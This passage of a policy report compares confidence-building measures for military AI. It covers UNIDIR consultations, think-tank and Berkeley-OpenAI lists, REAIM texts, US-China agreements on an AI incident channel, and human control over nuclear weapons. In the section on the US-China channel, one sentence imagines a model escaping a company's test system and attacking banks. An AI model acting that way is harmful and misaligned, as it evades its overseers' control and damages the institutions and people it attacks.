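Government representatives attended alongside outside experts, some from Western institutes and others from bodies such as the Organization of Turkic States and the African Observatory on Responsible AI. Afina and Persi Paoli add that participants included policymakers, lawyers and technical specialists, some of them from armed forces. Before each of the four in-person meetings, participants spent a day working through scenarios. In one, a country bought AI surveillance systems from abroad, and in another, officers had to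 make quick decisions during a tense confrontation.

Afina names the expert organisations but not the governments that attended, so readers cannot tell from her findings whether particular rivals agreed on anything. She stresses that differences between regions do not have to prevent international cooperation. The two organisers probably welcomed this conclusion, since they sponsor the UN resolutions on military AI and help fund the UNIDIR programme that published her study.

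Every region gave priority to capacity-building. Some armed forces had teams that worked only on AI, but in most, the same people probably handled every new technology as well as cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure. Governments wanted training for both the officers who use AI systems and the officials who buy them. Several African representatives asked for technical working groups on data, computing power and the difficulty of explaining an AI system's output. Such groups would let specialists from neighbouring countries get to know one another, which could make it easier for them to discuss an accident later.

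African governments also wanted to depend less on Western technology. In Asia, where many territorial disputes are at sea, governments were interested in autonomous vessels because communication links often fail far from shore. They insisted on thorough acceptance tests to make sure that systems bought abroad worked in local waters. Neighbouring states would also care about the results, because if a patrol vessel continues its mission after losing contact, a foreign captain who approaches it has nobody to call.

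Access to AI is hard to separate from the third concern, its use by armed groups. The cheap drones and freely available software that help a small navy watch for pirates can also help pirates watch for the navy. Participants wanted to stop such misuse without controls that would keep the technology from poorer countries.

Three of the regions worried about armed groups in different ways:

- **In Africa**, where one research project counted more than 30 armed conflicts involving such groups, governments emphasised human rights and the effects on trade and development.
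- **In the group that met in Istanbul**, governments asked how anyone could hold armed groups legally responsible, and how to compensate civilian victims.
- **In Latin America and the Caribbean**, governments were mainly concerned with organised crime. The consultation there covered policing and border security as well as military AI, and some states feared that a ban on certain systems would leave them weaker than the gangs they were fighting.

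Most CBMs are of little direct use against armed groups, because these groups will not give notice of their exercises or name a point of contact. But CBMs could help governments avoid blaming each other for what these groups do. If militants launch a captured drone across a border, the country it hits may assume that the neighbour's army sent it. A contact point would let the neighbour explain that the drone was stolen, and the explanation would be more believable if the neighbour had reported the theft at the time.

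Some small Caribbean states have agreed to let larger countries help them fight crime on their territory. Afina reports that these operations often use AI, and that the larger countries frequently disclose so little about the AI that the host government cannot hold anyone accountable. Participants thought transparency standards would help. For example, the visiting force could tell its host before an operation which systems it will use, what data they collect and who can stop them. This would protect a weak state from a partner it has invited in, whereas older CBMs mostly assume two armed forces that might fight each other.

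Governments also differed on what should come next. African states generally put a regional agreement ahead of a global one, because they thought global rules would have to be too general to fit local conditions. There was support for formal rules in the Istanbul group, and some saw a code of conduct as a useful alternative to a treaty. European and North American governments were divided between binding and voluntary rules. Latin American governments disagreed about whether to begin with legal and technical requirements or with political norms.

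CBMs received little attention. Afina mentions them in connection with talks that officials below the highest level, such as those in foreign ministries, might continue when political leaders are deadlocked. Participants more often asked for regular exchanges of information and good practices. Like the ASEAN ministers, they mostly wanted these in order to learn how to use AI well.

The connection to CBMs was more explicit in the second round of consultations, in 2025. Some participants suggested that governments describe how they already use AI, both as a lesson for others and as a CBM. Their examples included AI-assisted surveillance at sea and "smart camps" for peacekeepers. Such uses are easy to disclose because they threaten nobody, but for the same reason, disclosing them can provide only limited reassurance.

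Participants in 2025 also discussed South Asia, where they saw a lack of mutual trust and feared that AI could speed up a conventional conflict until one side used nuclear weapons. Afina writes that these fears showed how important CBMs are. India and Pakistan both belong to CICA, so they could raise the subject there without creating a new forum.

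## How multilateral lists compare with bilateral and think-tank lists

American researchers published lists of confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI before UNIDIR suggested its ten in 2024, and the American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a few measures. Hotlines, notice of deployments and markings for autonomous systems each appear on at least one of these other lists but not on UNIDIR's. Much of this contrast comes from differences in who wrote the lists, for whom, and about what kind of AI, so the omissions do not by themselves show that multilateral forums avoid such measures.

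### The CNAS list of 2021

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote *AI and International Stability* (2021) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank whose donors include defence companies and the US government. Puscas's framing paper had already described their idea for an agreement on autonomous incidents. Scharre had helped draft the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz later led the Pentagon office that revised it.

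Horowitz and Scharre think fears of an AI arms race are overblown, because armed forces were spending fairly little on AI and adopting it much as they had adopted computers. They worry more about inadvertent war. A human crew can interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" when a foreign patrol boat does something odd. An autonomous boat follows its programmed rules even when they no longer make sense, so a commander who sends it into disputed waters has fixed its reactions in advance.

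Some measures are broad, such as unofficial meetings between academics, talks between armed forces and codes of conduct. To discourage rushed testing, governments could disclose some information about how they test AI systems, work towards common standards and support civilian safety research. Others are narrower and deal with particular weapons. Besides the incidents agreement, Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of certain areas, committing to human control over nuclear launches, and banning uncrewed platforms that carry nuclear weapons.

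Marking uncrewed patrol boats would tell a foreign captain that software might have caused a boat's abrupt turn, and that nobody on board will answer the radio. Anyone nearby can see a light or a painted sign, which avoids the difficulty of inspecting code. But the captain would also learn that sinking the boat would kill nobody. A navy that relies on rivals not knowing which of its boats have crews would probably refuse to mark them.

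A year earlier, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), had made similar suggestions about nuclear weapons. It recommended that nuclear-armed states be more open about military AI, work together on its safety and discuss limits on its use in nuclear forces. *Advancing human control of military AI*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, covers only the United States and China. In it, an American and a Chinese author each consider what their governments could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security.

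### A list for foundation models

A workshop held by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California led to a different kind of list, which covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published it in 2023 as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*. The many co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as CNAS researchers. Two of the co-authors were Marina Favaro, who had proposed updating the Vienna Document, and Andrew Lohn, whom Puscas interviewed for her taxonomy of risks.

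The participants identified six measures:

- crisis hotlines;
- sharing information about incidents;
- "cards" that describe what a model can do and where it fails;
- watermarks and records of where content came from, which could help a government to check whether a video of a rival's president is genuine;
- joint exercises, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave;
- sharing datasets and methods of evaluation.

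Companies could carry out several of these measures without waiting for governments, since most developers of such models are private. There is a precedent in outer space. Puscas reports that governments argued for so long over how to implement their space measures that commercial operators began defining their own best practices, which she calls "unofficial CBMs". In cyber security, many technicians saw the diplomats' measures as a new name for standards they already followed.

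A company's disclosures can build only limited confidence between states. If OpenAI publishes a model card, Chinese officials can read about the model's weaknesses, but not about how an American intelligence agency has adapted it. OpenAI also cannot make promises on the agency's behalf. AI companies have an interest in presenting voluntary steps as sufficient, although the list's many contributors from outside the industry mean that it reflects more than OpenAI's preferences.

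### The REAIM texts

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits are a useful comparison because many governments take part in them outside the UN. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action after the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. It invited states to write national strategies and principles for military AI and to exchange good practices. The Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit of September 2024 went further by encouraging legal reviews, testing, training and exchanges of lessons learned, and by calling for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It also encouraged confidence-building measures but did not specify any. About 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not.

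At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a text with 20 principles, according to Reuters. Neither the United States nor China signed. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Governments are also to share information about how they oversee military AI, as far as national security permits. A government can satisfy this transparency measure by sharing very little.

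### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Under the Trump administration, AI became part of economic diplomacy. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had discussed AI in their trade consultations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

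Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month produced two measures: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text had "in November".

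The channel has reached the fourth of the five stages, a commitment, because both governments have agreed to establish it. It is unclear whether it has reached the fifth. The 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable's route and the number of teleprinters, but Washington and Beijing have published very little about how their channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

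The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. For example, if a model escaped from a Chinese company's test system and began attacking American banks, the Chinese government could tell Washington that nobody had ordered the attack. This is close to the crisis hotline on the Berkeley–OpenAI list. But China would be admitting a failure to its main rival, and Bessent has already complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. For the channel to work, American officials would have to treat a warning as more than evidence for that complaint.

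A stray naval drone would fit better under another agreement from the same visit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum, like the Vienna Document's incident procedure, is not specific to AI.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that is developing its own global system for crisis communications, so they have a stake in the idea. But experience with cyber contacts supports their argument. The OSCE and the UN both found that they had to keep testing their lists, and officials who meet regularly are more likely to recognise a caller's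 voice and know what that person can decide.

Bessent expected the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he looked forward to exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before their release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) suggests that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move the talks from sharing information towards common requirements. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

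On the 24th, five days after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Caixin still described the November round of the dialogue as scheduled, so it is uncertain whether officials held it on time.

### The measures side by side

In the table below, a dash means a list has no separate entry for the measure. The REAIM column combines the texts of all three summits. The last column covers official talks since 2024.

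| Measure | UNIDIR 2024 | ASEAN 2025 | CNAS 2021 | Berkeley–OpenAI 2023 | REAIM 2023–2026 | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline or incident channel | – | – | – | Yes | – | Agreed in 2026 |
| Sharing information on past incidents | Only as a topic for unofficial experts | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Notice of deployments | – | – | Within an incidents agreement | – | – | – |
| Marking autonomous systems | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
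| Code of conduct or rules of behaviour | Yes | – | Yes | – | General principles | – |
| Human control over nuclear use | – | – | Yes | – | Yes, in 2024 | Yes, in 2024 |
| Exchanges between armed forces | Yes | Lessons learned | Yes | – | Good practices | Crisis communications, not specific to AI |
| Testing practice | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expected topic |
| Civilian research on AI safety | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
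| Legal reviews of weapons | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| National strategies | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Training and capacity-building | For legal reviewers | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Model documentation and watermarks | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| UN expert group on CBMs | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |

UNIDIR's list has more in common with the CNAS list than with the ASEAN statement. The UNIDIR and CNAS lists both include talks between armed forces, codes of conduct, testing practice and civilian research. Puscas, who wrote UNIDIR's list, knew Horowitz and Scharre's work for CNAS, so this overlap is weak evidence that diplomats and think tanks reached the same conclusions independently.

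National strategies and legal reviews appear in both UNIDIR's list and the REAIM texts. Only the expert group is unique to UNIDIR. The clearer difference is between lists meant for many governments, which include advice on what each can do domestically, and lists by American researchers, who were more concerned with countries and companies that already build advanced systems.

The outside lists also differ from one another. Hotlines are on the Berkeley–OpenAI list and in the US–China agreement but have no entry of their own on the CNAS list. Only Horowitz and Scharre propose markings or notice of deployments. Testing is the most widely shared subject, but what it would involve varies. A UNIDIR exchange might consist of a government publishing general advice, while Bessent expects American and Chinese officials to compare how they test models.

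### Why the lists differ

Demand for capacity-building best explains what the multilateral lists add. Governments in every region asked for it at the 2024 consultations, and ASEAN's ministers included it in their own statement. A state that lacks lawyers who understand AI cannot explain its legal reviews to a neighbour, so training such lawyers may have to come before any transparency measure. Similarly, Puscas treats published defence strategies as an early form of CBM because other countries can learn from them what principles a government intends to follow. A pair of leading AI powers has less need for capacity-building.

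This demand does not explain the omissions, because a government can ask for training and still want a hotline. The number of parties does not seem to explain them either. Connecting every pair of the UN's 193 members would take 18,528 separate lines, but one shared directory avoids the need for them, as it has for cyber contacts. The Helsinki rules showed that notification can also work among many parties. Marking might even work better in a large forum, since ships of every country already show common navigation lights, and a sign that only two navies recognise would confuse everyone else.

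Rivalry matters more in bilateral lists than in multilateral ones. Some delegates at UNIDIR's workshop observed that adversaries had historically been the ones to agree CBMs, either bilaterally or at the UN, and that talks are easier to start once states have specific uses of AI in mind. The United States and China, for example, know where their ships and aircraft meet, and in 2014 they signed memorandums on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe behaviour during encounters at sea. States drafting a list for all UN members cannot assume that those members' forces meet in any particular place.

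Still, confidence-building measures can come from groups other than a pair of rival states, and such a pair may adopt few of them. The OSCE adopted its cyber contacts with both Russia and NATO members taking part, and researchers and companies put crisis hotlines on the Berkeley–OpenAI list. The American and Chinese governments have announced nothing on marking drones or giving notice of AI deployments. They chose a measure that requires little of either side until something goes wrong.

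Scope explains some of the differences between the lists. The Berkeley–OpenAI list includes watermarks and model cards because it covers foundation models, which produce text and images, whereas Horowitz and Scharre were writing about armed forces. Scope does not explain why UNIDIR's list omits hotlines, since UNIDIR considered both civilian and military AI.

The absence of notification and accident reporting from UNIDIR's 2024 list has more to do with who wrote it. A single researcher, Puscas, compiled the list to start a discussion, and no government negotiated it. She departs from older models because, she argues, AI is so complex and has so many uses that existing CBMs may be of little or no use as templates. UNIDIR's 2025 road map, which she co-wrote, includes both measures, so multilateral work does not always omit them.

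The ASEAN and REAIM texts are better evidence of what states will accept, because governments negotiated them, and they too lack hotlines and notification measures. But they are mostly statements of principle, which seldom include such measures, and ASEAN's defence ministers already had a communications link they could use for a stray drone. Governments have so far left these measures out of their multilateral texts on AI, although they have accepted them for cyberattacks and troop movements.

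### Human control over nuclear weapons in two venues

Two rival states and the General Assembly have both considered human control of nuclear weapons, which allows a closer comparison. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that the two countries had never agreed on this before, and that China had resisted talks on nuclear arms for months. A year later the Assembly adopted a broader demand for human control in resolution 80/23, although the United States and five other nuclear-armed states voted against it.

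| | Lima statement, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What humans must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| Who accepted it | The United States and China | 118 states |
| Form | A statement by two presidents | A recommendation adopted by vote |
| Way to check compliance | None | None |

Suppose an early-warning program misidentifies a satellite launch as an attack and recommends retaliation. If the president reads the recommendation and gives the order, a human has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires. The resolution would also require human control over the warning system, where the error began. That would do more to prevent this accident, but nuclear powers would have to accept limits on systems they keep secret.

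The Lima statement was less demanding. The Biden administration had set out its own policy on human control the month before, so the United States did not have to change anything. The statement was still valuable because China had not given the United States this assurance before, and it came directly from the leader who would give the order.

A change of president complicates the comparison, since Biden agreed to the Lima statement and Trump's officials voted against the resolution. But Trump reached a similar understanding with Xi in November 2026, at least by the American account. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the two leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So the administration that rejected the Assembly's text was willing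 to endorse human control in a bilateral meeting, and not only over nuclear weapons.

However, Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. He then spoke only of major operations, which would not cover that choice. Chinese state media gave a vaguer account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for the two countries to coordinate on its security risks, but it does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, the Lima statement remains the firmer commitment,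 though it is narrower.

The Trump administration's choice of venue fits its opposition to global regulation of AI, which Trump expressed at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China would rather use both the UN and bilateral talks. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China also wanted to continue its dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

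The Seoul summit shows that a large group can agree on the principle too. The United States, under Biden, was among the roughly 60 governments that endorsed human control over nuclear use, in wording close to the pledge it made with France and the United Kingdom in 2022. China stayed out of the Seoul text, which it could do without voting against it, and then accepted the principle in Lima two months later. China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul document, but the sequence suggests that a government's refusal to sign a multilateral text is a poor guide to what it will accept in private talks with a rival.

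A bilateral statement also leaves out most nuclear-armed states. Together, the Lima statement and the 2022 pledge cover the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, but not Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. An early-warning failure between India and Pakistan would leave both governments much less time to check than one between the United States and China.
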